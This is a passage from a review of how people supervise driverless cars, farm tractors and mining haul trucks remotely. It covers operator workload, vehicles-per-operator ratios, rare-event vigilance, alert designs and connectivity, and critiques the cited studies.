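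Their explanation is that a stationary car feels like an unfinished task, which bothers the person watching, and that people generally prefer doing something to waiting. They think an amber border weakens the urge to act because it suggests that the software has registered the stop.

There may be a simpler reason. Participants had learned that amber meant "probably temporary", which would explain why they relaxed when they saw it. If the border stayed green during the altered stops, the screen gave conflicting information, since green meant that the car was moving while the timer showed that it wasn't. Calling for help would then have been a sensible response to what looked like a fault. The comparison also rests on only four altered stops per person, all at the end of a trial.

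The rest of the data suggest that time and uncertainty were the main causes of needless interventions. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 54 percent of needless interventions, traffic lights for 22 percent and congestion for 17 percent. The passenger stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the forward camera did not show what the passengers were doing. One participant explained that as time passed without news, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction. Several asked for a camera inside the car or more messages about the passengers.

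People relied on the car's own message more than on anything else. When the car requested help, they gave it 92 percent of the time, and when it didn't, they left the car alone 94 percent of the time. This could reflect good judgement or simple obedience to the message. The point of having someone watch is to catch cars that are in trouble but don't request help. The 94 percent figure doesn't show how often people did this, because it combines those cars with cars that were only waiting at a light.

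Bogg and Birrell recommend a design in which a car confirms that it is behaving as expected and sends nothing when its software is unsure. Operators would learn to check a car when it sends no message. However, if the software misread a scene with full confidence, the car would still send the confirmation, and the operator would most likely believe it.

### Missed events and needless interventions

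An operator watching for trouble has to decide how much evidence is enough to call the remote driver. Calling at the first sign of a delay means missing very little but wasting a lot of the driver's time. The longer the operator waits to be sure, the less time is wasted, but the more problems are missed. A clearer picture or a better message can reduce both kinds of error, while a change in the operator's caution reduces one only by increasing the other.

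The trade-off between missed calls and needless ones gets worse as trouble becomes rarer. Suppose a fleet's cars stop 1,000 times and 100 of those stops need help. An operator who calls a remote driver for 90 percent of the stops that need help, and for 5 percent of those that don't, makes 90 useful calls and 45 needless ones. If the software improves so that only 10 stops in 1,000 need help, an equally skilled operator makes 9 useful calls and about 50 needless ones. The remote drivers then find nothing wrong more than five times out of six. They will complain, and the operator can reduce the needless calls only by demanding stronger evidence, which means missing more of the 10 cars that are stuck.

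People make this adjustment even if nobody complains. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport X-ray checks, describes how searchers become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. They raise fewer false alarms but also find a smaller share of the targets. Reluctance is only part of the problem, because they also look at fewer objects in each image.

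Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, used data from five online experiments to test whether drivers miss even very dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Licensed drivers saw a third of a second of real dashcam footage and decided whether it contained a hazard that called for an immediate response. In most of the experiments, half the clips in one session contained a hazard, compared with 4 percent in the other. Drivers missed hazards about twice as often when they were rare, and the miss rate at least doubled even for the quarter of clips that other drivers had rated most dangerous. In one experiment, the researchers told half the participants about the effect beforehand, which made no difference.

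The doubling may not carry over to a control room, because a remote operator gets much longer than a third of a second and these drivers watched only one clip at a time, but the direction of the effect probably does. The effect was also weaker when drivers didn't learn after each clip whether they had been right, and an operator in a quiet control room may go for hours without that feedback.

Remedies for missed targets tend to increase false alarms. Untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of the targets in a visual search when targets are rare, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. One group of researchers tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It added short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. A control room could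 do something similar by inserting staged breakdowns into the video feeds, but it would have to accept more false alarms.

Warnings from the machine can also be wrong. In a later study, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played beeps to drivers who were watching road videos. When every video contained a hazard, a beep helped drivers locate it faster, even if the beep came a tenth of a second late. The benefit disappeared when the researchers added videos with no hazard and let the beep sound during some of them, even for the group whose beeps matched the video 80 percent of the time. These drivers already found about 93 percent of the hazards, so the beeps had little room to help. The result still raises doubts about the amber border in Coventry, which the Coventry researchers had set to appear in about two-thirds of all stops, most of them harmless.

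The Coventry participants probably micro-managed three cars because they had time to stare at each stop and grow uneasy about it. The rarity of real trouble can't explain the micro-managing. Each car got stuck equally often however many there were, so people with three cars saw fewer stops in total, but presumably about the same share of those stops were real trouble.

### Two cars, or four, or five

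Research at North Carolina State University points to fewer vehicles per operator. In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, Shoffner and Feng (2024) had people watch one or two simulated vehicles for automation failures. Participants were about as accurate with two vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher. The researchers present this as an initial look at the problem.

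In NC State's news release *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), Jing Feng, a psychologist and one of the two researchers, says research shows that people monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. Feng calls monitoring four "simply too mentally taxing". The release doesn't name the study behind the claim about four.

This appears to contradict the Coventry study, where people did better with five cars than with three. The difference in tasks may explain why. The Coventry participants had a timer and a message for every car and were looking for cars that had stopped. A failure of automation may be much harder to see if the vehicle keeps moving. The Coventry participants with three cars also intervened too much, whereas Feng describes people who can't keep up. Settling the question would require testing the same people on both tasks with the same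 screens. Until then, five is the more encouraging of the two figures, and the only one supported by a described experiment.

Feng and three colleagues have proposed that remote operators get more information from the system and follow the vehicles more closely, so that they can anticipate problems. Operators today mostly wait until a vehicle prompts them, and by then they may be bored or know nothing about its surroundings. Feng expects the change to bring faster responses and fewer bad decisions. The team has not yet tested the idea but hopes to do so in simulations or controlled settings, with operators who oversee several vehicles.

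The proposal would move operators from answering requests back towards watching, and watching limits how many vehicles a person can handle. An operator who follows two cars closely may well respond better than one who waits for calls from 20, but few companies would pay for it. The Coventry results offer evidence for and against the proposal. Participants wanted more information, especially about passengers, and its absence led to needless calls. But those with only three cars, who could watch most closely, were the ones who interfered too much.

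The NC State work also raises the question of which vehicles to assign to one operator. If two of an operator's cars are close together, a third vehicle driving erratically could cause an emergency for both at once, so it would be safer to assign cars in different places. However, the operator would then have to keep two separate scenes in mind. The drone experiments by Porat and colleagues suggest this is a drawback, because single operators did better when the areas they were watching overlapped.

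The Coventry participants also had somebody else to do the driving, which a real control room would have to pay for. In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023) measured how well people monitor vehicles when they also have to drive. They built a copy of the control station that Valeo, the French parts supplier, uses for four vehicles at a time. Sixteen people watched for low batteries, frozen camera pictures and traffic jams on a vehicle's route, sometimes while also steering a simulated vehicle with a wheel and pedals. While driving, they missed about 27 percent more alerts and took about a quarter longer to react.

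Counting the remote drivers as well as the watchers lowers the number of cars per employee. Suppose four people watch five cars each. If each car needs a remote driver every ten minutes, as in the experiment, and each case takes three minutes, the 20 cars produce 120 cases an hour, or six hours of work. That takes at least six drivers, so at least ten people look after 20 cars. If each car needs help only once every two hours, one driver is enough and is busy half the time. Five people then look after 20 cars, or four cars per person, but the four watchers spend their shift looking out for an event that each sees about once every 24 minutes.

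### Warnings on the skin

Some Coventry participants found too many on-screen messages distracting, and Coventry University suggested sounds or spoken alerts instead. Alerts could also use touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University wear a vest with 40 small vibrating motors.

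The participants supervised one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. It travelled by itself for about ten seconds, then a warning sounded and up to three other vehicles approached. Participants had only the camera pictures in some trials, the pictures and the vest in others, and only the vest, with the screens off, in the rest. The vest buzzed at a point on the body matching the direction of each threat. Participants took as long as they liked to say how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, and then rated their own awareness and workload.

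| Warning | Awareness score, car | Awareness score, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Pictures and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness higher with the vest, and the differences in workload between the three kinds of warning were negligible. The drone was harder than the car in every respect. Threats to the drone could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the car, and the vest had to signal height as well as direction. The experiment can't show which of these differences made the drone harder.

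Surprisingly, people with blank screens felt more aware of their surroundings than people whose screens showed pictures. The score adds up how well people think they understand the situation and how much attention they have available, then subtracts how demanding it seems. Removing the pictures can therefore raise the score by making the situation seem less demanding, without making anyone better informed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this kind of score follows people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. They also asked participants where the threats were, which would have tested knowledge directly, but they don't report how often the answers were right.

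The vest fits what the Coventry participants asked for, which was clear and timely information that didn't add to the clutter on the screen. But every trial contained a threat, and the vest never gave a false alarm. Song and Wolfe's beeps also worked under those conditions, but stopped working once some of them were false. The people wearing the vest also didn't have to notice anything unprompted or choose between several vehicles. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the vest would still help in longer sessions where less happens, which is when an operator with five cars would need it most.

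## Farm tractors and harvesters supervised from a screen

The people in the Coventry study had nothing to do except watch, but a farmer usually buys a driverless tractor to have time for other jobs. The farmer follows the tractor's work on a phone or tablet between those jobs.

In spring 2026 Quint Pottinger, who farms near New Haven, Kentucky, set out to plant about 2,000 acres (800 hectares) of corn and soybeans with a driverless John Deere tractor. He hoped to check its work on an iPad only once every six hours (Miller, 2026, *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm*). The tractor drives itself with a $70,000 kit from Sabanto, an Iowa company that supports 200 to 300 such kits in the United States, Canada and Australia. Tractors with these kits also till soil and mow turf farms. Driverless planting is still unusual, and by one estimate fewer than 50 American farmers were doing it that spring.

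### Setting up the job

To set up a job in Sabanto's app, the farmer starts by marking on a map where the tractor may and may not work, then chooses a tractor and an implement (the tool it pulls) and plans how to cover the ground. The farmer then splits the job into missions, each with a turn-by-turn path. Several tractors can run missions from the same job at once.

To use John Deere's autonomous system for tillage, or loosening the soil, a farmer drives the large 9RX tractor into a field they have already mapped, chooses how to till it, adjusts the tool and leaves, the company's Michael Porter explains in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025). Sixteen cameras on the cab roof give a 360-degree view around the tractor and its tool, and the farmer can watch the images at home, according to Progressive Farmer's *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades* (2025).

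Planning affects how often the tractor needs a person. When Pottinger sowed 500 acres without a driver in autumn 2025, he at first dealt with fuel, seed and maintenance as each came up. This was inefficient, so he began setting acre limits that made all three fall due together. This lengthened the tractor's neglect time in the fan-out formula without changing its software.

Pottinger planned four checks a day for the spring. In the morning, whoever came to work from the planter's direction would fill it with seed and fuel. Pottinger would check it at noon, whoever was nearest would check it at the end of the working day, and Pottinger would look once more from home at about 11 p.m. If the seed wouldn't last the night, he could instruct the tractor to drive to the seed tender, which carries the supply, when the planter ran low.

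Because the tractor cannot legally drive itself on public roads, Pottinger gave up some fields and kept others he might have dropped, so that he could send the planter between most of them over private land. It would need to use a public road only three or four times.

### When the tractor stops

*Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, describes an earlier project in which a supervisor assigned work to a group of orchard tractors but did not have to watch their live video. When a tractor's sensors detected something ahead that its software could not identify, the tractor stopped and sent a warning. The supervisor then looked at the video to identify the object and either cleared the tractor to continue or sent a worker to remove the obstacle.

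Pottinger gets alerts about the planter as well as the tractor. He can fix a problem from the iPad, perhaps by changing the planting depth, or let planting continue if the problem is minor. Otherwise, he can send the tractor to a set place, such as the seed tender, where someone can inspect it.

A remote operator can do less in soft ground. According to Fleet Maintenance's *Autonomous tractors usher in new operators, technicians* (2024), which draws on a Sabanto job advertisement, a tractor pauses automatically if its wheels get stuck in a wet spot, and remote staff mark the spot as one to avoid. That should keep the tractor from driving in again, but if it has sunk too far to get out, somebody has to come and pull it free.

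According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*, when John Deere's first driverless tractor, the 8R, stopped for an unknown object, it sent images to several reviewers, who judged them independently. If they all agreed that it was a false alarm, they restarted the tractor without involving the farmer. John Deere said this check took about 23 seconds. Requiring agreement protects against one careless reviewer but not against a bad image, because mud on a lens hides the same thing from all of them.

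Even short checks add up if there are many of them. Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) reports that the 8R sometimes stopped for birds, and that its developers had not expected so many. At 23 seconds a check, stopping for 30 birds an hour would keep the tractor idle for eleven and a half minutes.

Designers can make the software less cautious, but then it will miss more real obstacles. Mann and colleagues cite an earlier research group that preferred false alarms and proposed using people as "remote troubleshooters" to check them. That makes sense in an open field. The danger, as in the experiments with rare road hazards, is that a person who has cleared 500 alarms caused by birds and dust clouds may clear the next one without looking properly.

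### Who answers the alerts

Farmers can monitor their own Sabanto tractors, but the company found that many were too busy to respond to notifications in time. It began offering a subscription in which its employees, called virtual field operators, monitor the tractors for them, according to The Western Producer's *Sabanto adds more compatible models* (2024). Farm staff park the tractor in a field and tell the operator what work it should do. The operator then starts the tractor, monitors it and moves it from field to field.

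In October 2024 Craig Rupp, Sabanto's chief executive, said that one such operator watched over about 12 systems on five farms. They may not all have been running at once. Rupp also said the tractors don't need constant watching, only someone who can respond to their messages. Her job is therefore mostly remote assistance, unlike the monitoring in the Coventry study.

Carbon Robotics sells an autonomy kit for two series of John Deere tractors and supervises the tractors itself. According to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*, trained staff at a remote operations centre monitor the tractors and deal with stops, for example when a coyote or an irrigation pipe is in the way. With John Deere's second-generation system, the customer follows the machine through a phone app with live video, images and data, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils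 New Autonomous Machines*. In Porter's account, one customer leaves one tractor to work, and Pottinger's planting in 2026 also involved one tractor. Of these examples, only Sabanto's figure from 2024 shows someone supervising a group of machines.

Even that figure leaves out the farmer's trips to the field when a tractor needs hands-on help. Rupp expects these to be rare. In an invented example, 12 tractors each stop once every three hours, which makes four stops an hour. If each stop takes two minutes to deal with on screen, the remote operator spends eight minutes an hour on them. If one stop in ten also requires a 40-minute visit, the farms' own staff spend an average of 16 minutes an hour on visits, twice as long as the remote operator spends on screen. The staff also fill the seed and fuel tanks.

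Mann and colleagues compared four places to supervise from: the cab of another machine in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office and somewhere off the farm. For large grain farms they favoured the edge of the field, where a person can bring supplies, make repairs and respond quickly. They doubted that many farmers would accept paid outsiders to service their machines, because farmers like to be self-sufficient and much of their work can't wait. Sabanto's arrangement avoids some of this difficulty because outsiders monitor the tractors on screen and the farm does the repairs. But the person who first sees a problem may be hundreds of miles from the tractor.

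### Live video or status indicators

The University of Manitoba in Canada set up an agricultural ergonomics laboratory in the late 1990s, expecting automation to change the farmer's job. Its researchers later asked farmers and designers what a person supervising a driverless crop sprayer should see on the screen, and most wanted live video.

Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, tested how much people would use visual information. One screen showed recordings from four cameras on a small sprayer behind a lawn tractor. A second screen showed a map, dials for readings such as speed and tank level, and an icon for each nozzle. Seventeen people did 24 trials of about two minutes, half with both screens and half with only the second. Each trial contained five or six faults, which participants marked on paper forms.

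At first, participants divided their time about equally between the indicator screen and the video screen. By the end, they spent almost 70 percent of it on the indicators and glanced at the video for a second or two at a time, mostly at the nozzles.

Their answers were correct 93.3 percent of the time when they had only the indicators, but 84.2 percent when they had the video screen as well. These averages appear to cover only faults that the indicators showed, so the video probably lowered the scores by drawing people's eyes away from the indicators. The largest drop was on the small dials, such as those for fuel and engine temperature, where the rate fell from 84.9 to 71.9 percent.

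Panfilov also staged faults that were visible only on the video, as if a sensor had failed. Participants found 35.3 percent of the blocked nozzles and 27 percent of the wrong speeds. They found only 2.7 percent of the errors in the height of the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, and never noticed when the sprayer left its path. Even so, all 17 thought a supervisor should have video, and most wanted it on demand. About three-quarters said it had improved their understanding of the machine.

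A later experiment at the same university had the opposite result. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, had 20 people with no farming experience supervise one simulated sprayer in two ten-minute trials. Both trials had indicators and a view of the field ahead, and one added two screens with video of the left and right booms. Each trial had eight faults, and participants reported the ones they noticed by clicking on them and choosing their names from a list.

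Participants identified 150 of 160 faults with the boom video and 126 of 160 without it. They also rated the version with video easier to use, giving it 80 points out of 100 compared with 64. Nunoo concludes that video made responses faster as well, but the average times were 3.0 seconds with it and 2.9 without, which is no real difference. The test of accuracy treated the 320 answers as independent, although each person gave 16 of them, so video's advantage in accuracy is less certain than it looks.

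Both results could be right, because the tasks differed. Panfilov's participants faced a new fault every 20 to 25 seconds and had four moving pictures to search. Nunoo's participants faced one about every 75 seconds, which left time to look at the boom and confirm what a red indicator meant. Video may help people understand a fault they have already noticed while making it harder to notice the next one. Three-quarters of Nunoo's participants preferred video on demand, which fits this explanation. Video on demand also uses less data, which helps when the connection is weak.

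The operator also needs useful camera views. In another Manitoba study, 29 experienced sprayer operators watched clips from ten viewpoints and preferred those showing the boom and nozzles, the field ahead, and the sprayer from above.

### Getting the attention of a busy supervisor

Video and dials don't help an operator who is looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) compared two ways to get the operator's attention when a fault occurs, a visual alert with a sound and a visual alert with a vibration. Twenty-five people took part in the study, which simulated one driverless sprayer.

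In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025), each participant sat in a tractor cab in the laboratory and searched the web for answers to farming questions on one monitor, while another below it showed the sprayer running. The vibration came from a small motor in a wristband. Participants pressed a button when they noticed an alert, both in quiet and with a recording of a combine harvester playing at 78 decibels.

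In quiet, people responded faster to the alert with vibration, taking 2.46 seconds on average, compared with 2.50 with sound. With the harvester noise, the averages were 2.45 and 2.49 seconds, and the researchers found no significant difference. About three-quarters of people preferred vibration. A difference of about 0.04 seconds is of no practical use to a farmer, and it is nearly the same in both conditions, so it is odd to conclude that vibration helps only in quiet.

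Results from the laboratory's other experiments are mixed. Mann and colleagues report an earlier experiment with seven kinds of alert, in which people responded fastest to light and vibration together. That advantage was statistically significant only with tractor noise, the reverse of the later finding. In the last study in Ezeagba's thesis, people without farming experience responded faster to sound than to vibration. Farmers preferred vibration, but the study included only five.

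Ezeagba also tested how well people understood alerts that used only one sense. In one experiment, 25 people had to identify which part of the sprayer the alert concerned and whether that part was working normally. In another, 25 different people had to judge how urgent the problem was and choose the matching action.

| Alert | Correct part and condition | Correct action for the urgency | Average time to choose an action |
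|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured letter on the screen | 145 of 150 | 201 of 225 | 7.0 s |
| Sound | 130 of 150 | 139 of 225 | 10.8 s |
| Vibration | 114 of 150 | 113 of 225 | 10.6 s |

The thesis concludes that visual alerts are most effective, but the comparison was uneven. On the screen, an N stood for nozzle, a B for boom and a T for tank. The sounds and vibrations used Morse code for the same letters, with different frequencies for the condition or urgency. Participants had to decode them while doing web searches, after only a short training session. Getting half of the vibrations right is quite good with nine possible answers. Spoken messages would have been a fairer comparison with the letters, and a phone can easily play them.

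All of these video and alert experiments involved a single sprayer, so they don't show how many machines one person can handle, though the web searches make them more like a farmer's day than the Coventry study was. With 12 tractors, an alert also has to identify the tractor and show how urgent its problem is. A buzz on the wrist would be enough to make someone look at the screen, but hardly enough to convey this information.

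The orchard project put one person in charge of several tractors. Panfilov cites a test in which the project's system was about 30 percent more productive than manual driving because of better routes, a steady speed and no breaks. That figure doesn't measure how well the supervisor noticed and handled problems.

### Poor work that looks normal

A tractor can drive perfectly and still ruin a crop if its implement fails. Obstacle sensors detect a person or a pole in the way, but not a blocked seed tube or a nozzle that has stopped spraying. A driver in the cab can look back at the implement, and often hears a problem before seeing it. On a combine harvester, for example, the threshing unit sounds different when too much crop goes in.

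Pottinger expects to plant seven acres an hour, or 42 acres between six-hourly checks. If one row in eight stopped sowing just after a check and no alert reached him, about five acres would be left unseeded by the next check. On the map, the tractor would seem to be working normally. The gaps would become obvious only when the rest of the corn came up, perhaps too late to replant without losing yield.

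He relies on a separate monitor from Precision Planting, which measures things like seed rate, depth and contact with the ground, and alerts him when a reading goes wrong. Bryce Baker, who works in marketing for the company, told Miller that this spares the farmer from constantly checking in. That is true for faults the monitor can measure, as long as its sensors work. If a sensor fails, video is a poor substitute, since Panfilov's participants missed most of the blocked nozzles even though they were looking for them.

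Manufacturers are adding sensors that measure the quality of the work. The Robot Report describes John Deere's FurrowVision, which uses three cameras and a projected laser line to measure the shape of the seed furrow. The system can adjust the pressure on the planter's wheels and alert the operator if the furrow gets worse. Sound may also provide useful information. Mann and colleagues report that software trained on recordings from a combine in a canola field identified with 99 percent accuracy whether the machine was idling, threshing, or threshing at 80 percent of capacity. The recordings came from one crop in identical conditions and contained no faults, so the study doesn't show that the software could recognise a blockage.

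Pottinger has also tried to make faults less likely by setting the machine up to work gently, which is part of the reason one person can leave it unattended for hours. He planned to run it at 3 miles an hour (about 5 km/h) rather than the usual 4½ to 5½, to place the seed at a more even depth. Buried rocks on his land can break the discs that open the furrow, so he uses air bags, which are more forgiving than hydraulic cylinders, to press the planting units into the ground. A slower tractor covers less ground per hour, but with no driver to pay or tire out, he could run it for an average of 16 hours a day.

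### Weak signals

A remote operator on a farm often has to rely on mobile networks in the areas where coverage is worst. Pottinger's tractor normally uses the mobile network for messages and for the corrections that make its satellite positioning precise. He added a Starlink satellite connection as a fallback, and because he can view the planter's monitor remotely only over an uninterrupted link. Rupp, in the *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2025), lists signal dropouts and tree cover among the difficulties tractors have navigating real fields.

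Mann and colleagues describe tests in which researchers sent video from a riding mower to a laptop 200 to 600 metres away, at four sites within an hour's drive of the Manitoba campus. The one-way delay was below 0.3 seconds in most cases, over both the mobile network and a direct radio link. The mobile network was faster than the radio link where coverage was good, but at one site with poor coverage it was useless, with delays of up to 86 seconds. A planter moving at 3 miles an hour travels about 115 metres in 86 seconds, so it could drag a fence post that far before its supervisor saw the problem.

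An alert contains far less data than video, so it may get through when video can't. But a supervisor who receives no alerts can't tell whether everything is fine or the connection has failed, unless the app shows when it last received data from the tractor. Remote commands also depend on the tractor's connection. Sabanto's *Autonomy System Overview* says operators can always stop and resume work from wherever they have an internet connection, but a command can't reach a tractor that is offline. A stop button on a phone therefore cannot be the main protection for anyone standing in front of the tractor.

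### People in the field

Fields are rarely closed to people. A farm worker may walk over to look at the crop, or a neighbour's child may follow a dog through the hedge. Even a remote operator who is watching takes seconds to respond, so the tractor has to detect the person and stop by itself.

John Deere says its second-generation system detects objects up to 24 metres away, compared with 16 metres for the first, and lets the tractor drive 40 percent faster. At the higher speed, the tractor has only about 7 percent more time before it reaches an object at the edge of that range, and it needs more distance to brake. The longer range therefore mostly allows the tractor to work faster.

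Sabanto's other listed safeguards are virtual boundaries that the system enforces, emergency stop buttons on the tractor and a handheld kill switch. The boundaries keep the tractor in the field, but people can still enter. The kill switch protects a worker who carries it, but not a stranger who doesn't know the tractor has no driver.

Restarting may be riskier than stopping. Suppose a blockage stops the planter and a farm worker drives out to clear it. The worker kneels beside a row unit, where a camera on the cab roof may not have a clear view. If the remote operator sees an empty field ahead and presses resume, the tractor will move off with the worker's hands in the planter. A driver in the cab and the worker could at least shout to each other. When a service company controls the tractor and the farm does the repairs, they need a rule that whoever is at the machine disables it first and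 that nobody else can restart it.

### A supervisor with another job

John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* promises farmers they can "complete two tasks at once". The benefit depends on how well the second task tolerates interruptions. In the Manitoba experiment with seven kinds of alert, people responded more slowly while playing a game than when they only watched the sprayer, but those who only watched got bored, yawned and fidgeted. A farmer doing another task may therefore respond more slowly, but watching a tractor for 16 hours would hardly be practical.

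Driving one machine while supervising another is hardest at harvest. A farmer driving a combine might supervise a driverless tractor that tills the ground behind it, or one that pulls the grain cart alongside. The combine has to empty its grain into a cart about ten times an hour, and John Deere (2025) describes this as an extremely tense moment that splits the operator's attention between unloading and cutting the crop. With unloading this frequent, an alert from the driverless tractor will often arrive at a bad time. The company now sells a camera that measures how full the cart is and automatically sends small position changes to the tractor pulling it, which reduces the driver's work.

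A driver who supervises another machine from the combine is close by if it needs help. But Mann and colleagues point out that if the driver gets out to deal with it, the combine stops too, and the whole harvest may stop. A farmer supervising from an office is further away but can leave the desk without stopping a second machine.

Delays cost less with small machines. Pottinger estimates that planting used to cost $2,800 an hour with large planters and now costs $828 with small ones. When the tractor stands still for half an hour because nobody has seen the alert, he loses three or four acres of progress, which the tractor can make up that night if the weather holds.

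A fault does more damage if the tractor keeps working while the alert goes unanswered. A sprayer with a blocked nozzle, for example, may miss a strip on every pass while the message sits unread. To limit the damage, the software could stop the machine or alert another person if nobody responds within ten minutes. But stopping for every minor fault would bring back the interruptions that the farmer bought the tractor to avoid.

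## Driverless haul trucks in Australian mines

Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue use driverless trucks to carry ore and waste rock out of open-pit iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region in the north of Western Australia. Each truck in Rio Tinto's early fleet could move about 290 tonnes per load, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto grows driverless truck fleet*. The companies close the mine roads to outsiders, track the vehicles on them and pay someone to look after the trucks for a whole shift. A farmer with a driverless tractor, by comparison, often has other work to do and can't keep every stranger out of the field.

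*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) counts 706 driverless haul trucks in Australia in 2022, out of 1,070 worldwide. Fleets have grown since. Komatsu delivered its 300th driverless truck to Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines in 2024 (AlCircle, *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*). That figure counts one maker's deliveries, so it isn't the size of the running fleet. Hancock Iron Ore finished converting all 78 trucks at its Roy Hill mine to driverless operation in late 2025, the magazine MINE reports.

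### How the mine keeps vehicles apart

The trucks follow routes on a digital map. Digging constantly changes a pit's shape, so mines usually update the routes and boundaries every day and send them to the trucks over Wi-Fi, according to E&MJ's *Optimizing Autonomous Haulage*. The control system directs each truck to an excavator or a dumping point and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it, known as its permission line. If another vehicle crosses that line, the truck brakes.

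People still have to work among the trucks. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that excavators need drivers because no manufacturer has automated loading. People also drive the graders that smooth the roads and the water carts that wet them. A vehicle entering the trucks' zone has to carry tracking equipment or follow an escort. The equipment reports the vehicle's position, and the control system keeps the trucks out of a protective "bubble" around it. A screen in the vehicle shows its driver where the trucks are and where they are about to go.

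A truck stops if it loses contact with the network. It uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect obstacles that aren't on the map. Workers can also halt the trucks with emergency-stop devices. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, also calls for procedures to isolate all or part of the zone and shut the machines down. Most of these protections don't depend on a controller noticing that two vehicles are about to collide.

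### What the controller does

Controllers used to work mainly at the mines, but companies are moving more of them to operations centres in cities such as Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Their job combines remote assistance with dispatching. Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine about the work people still did once the trucks were driverless. That work included building the virtual model of the mine, clearing objects that the trucks had detected, and calling trucks in to be loaded.

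If a truck doesn't tip its load, the controller can make it tip remotely, but has to check the signal light at the tipping point first. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite trucks tipping on a red light as an example of controller input error. Workers in the pit radio for permission to enter the zone, and the controller has to answer them while other people telephone or walk up to the desk. A grader driver could once radio a truck's driver directly, but now has to go through the control room.

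One controller, quoted in Pascoe's thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), said that a controller looked after 25 trucks on average and described the work as "relentless". This figure is one person's estimate for one mine. A second person, called a builder, maintained the digital map. Counting the builder, the ratio is 12 or 13 trucks per person in the control room, excluding the field workers who recover stopped trucks. By the fan-out formula, if each of the 25 trucks needed a minute of help at a time, each would have to run for 24 minutes between requests, and the controller would still have no free time.

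Operators of other mining machines handle far fewer at a time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe several arrangements:

| Machine | Machines per operator | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks in open pits | About 25, with a builder's help | Clears stops, directs trucks, answers calls |
| Bulldozers | Up to 4 | Drives the first push of each job remotely |
| Drill rigs | 3 at one workstation | Supervises the rigs and can drive them remotely |
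| Underground loaders | 3 | Fills every bucket by remote driving |

At the Northparkes mine in New South Wales, one person could control four loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. A loader needs its operator every time it fills its bucket, whereas a haul truck is loaded by an excavator with a driver on board. One controller can handle many haul trucks partly because someone else does the loading, which is the difficult part of the cycle.

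### Workload, alarms and awareness

For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021), Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years and worked as a controller for five months. Some rooms ran driverless trucks and others ran trucks with drivers. Chirgwin counted 232 tasks involved in running the fleet across the seven rooms. Controllers took part in 122 of them and were responsible for 52, three times as many as any other role.

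With driverless trucks, controllers had to act every few minutes, often on several things at once. Those who had expected automation to make their work easier found that it made it harder. Some went six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and Chirgwin saw several fall asleep at their desks. Moving controllers to a centre in the city seemed to improve their breaks, but most crews there were short-staffed, and many controllers drove for more than half an hour after a 12-hour shift.

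Automation caused only part of this workload. Companies also had controllers monitor conditions such as tyres and creek levels, and write reports by hand on events that the computers had already recorded. Dropping those tasks or hiring more controllers would help without changing the trucks. Chirgwin had worked as a controller and relied on observation and informal interviews. The study is therefore good evidence that controllers felt overloaded, but it can't show how many trucks one controller can handle.

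These controllers had too much to do rather than too little, but like Mackworth's observers, they can miss a warning. At Northparkes, the loaders sent operators many fault alarms that mattered only to engineers, and the operators had to acknowledge each one. They got so used to acknowledging alarms that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error. The mine responded by cutting the number of alarms.

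More information doesn't always help either. The Northparkes loaders had microphones, but operators left the sound off because the noise bothered them more than it helped. Yet a conference study of underground loader operators in *Track 8* lists missing sound and vibration among the weaknesses of remote work, along with heavy reliance on visual alarms. Both findings can be true if operators need to hear a particular fault but can't stand engine noise for a whole shift.

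A haul-truck controller can see where every truck is but depends on people in the pit to report how slippery the road is. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call this distributed situation awareness. No one has all the information, so people have to keep sharing what they know.

### A turn the water cart driver did not expect

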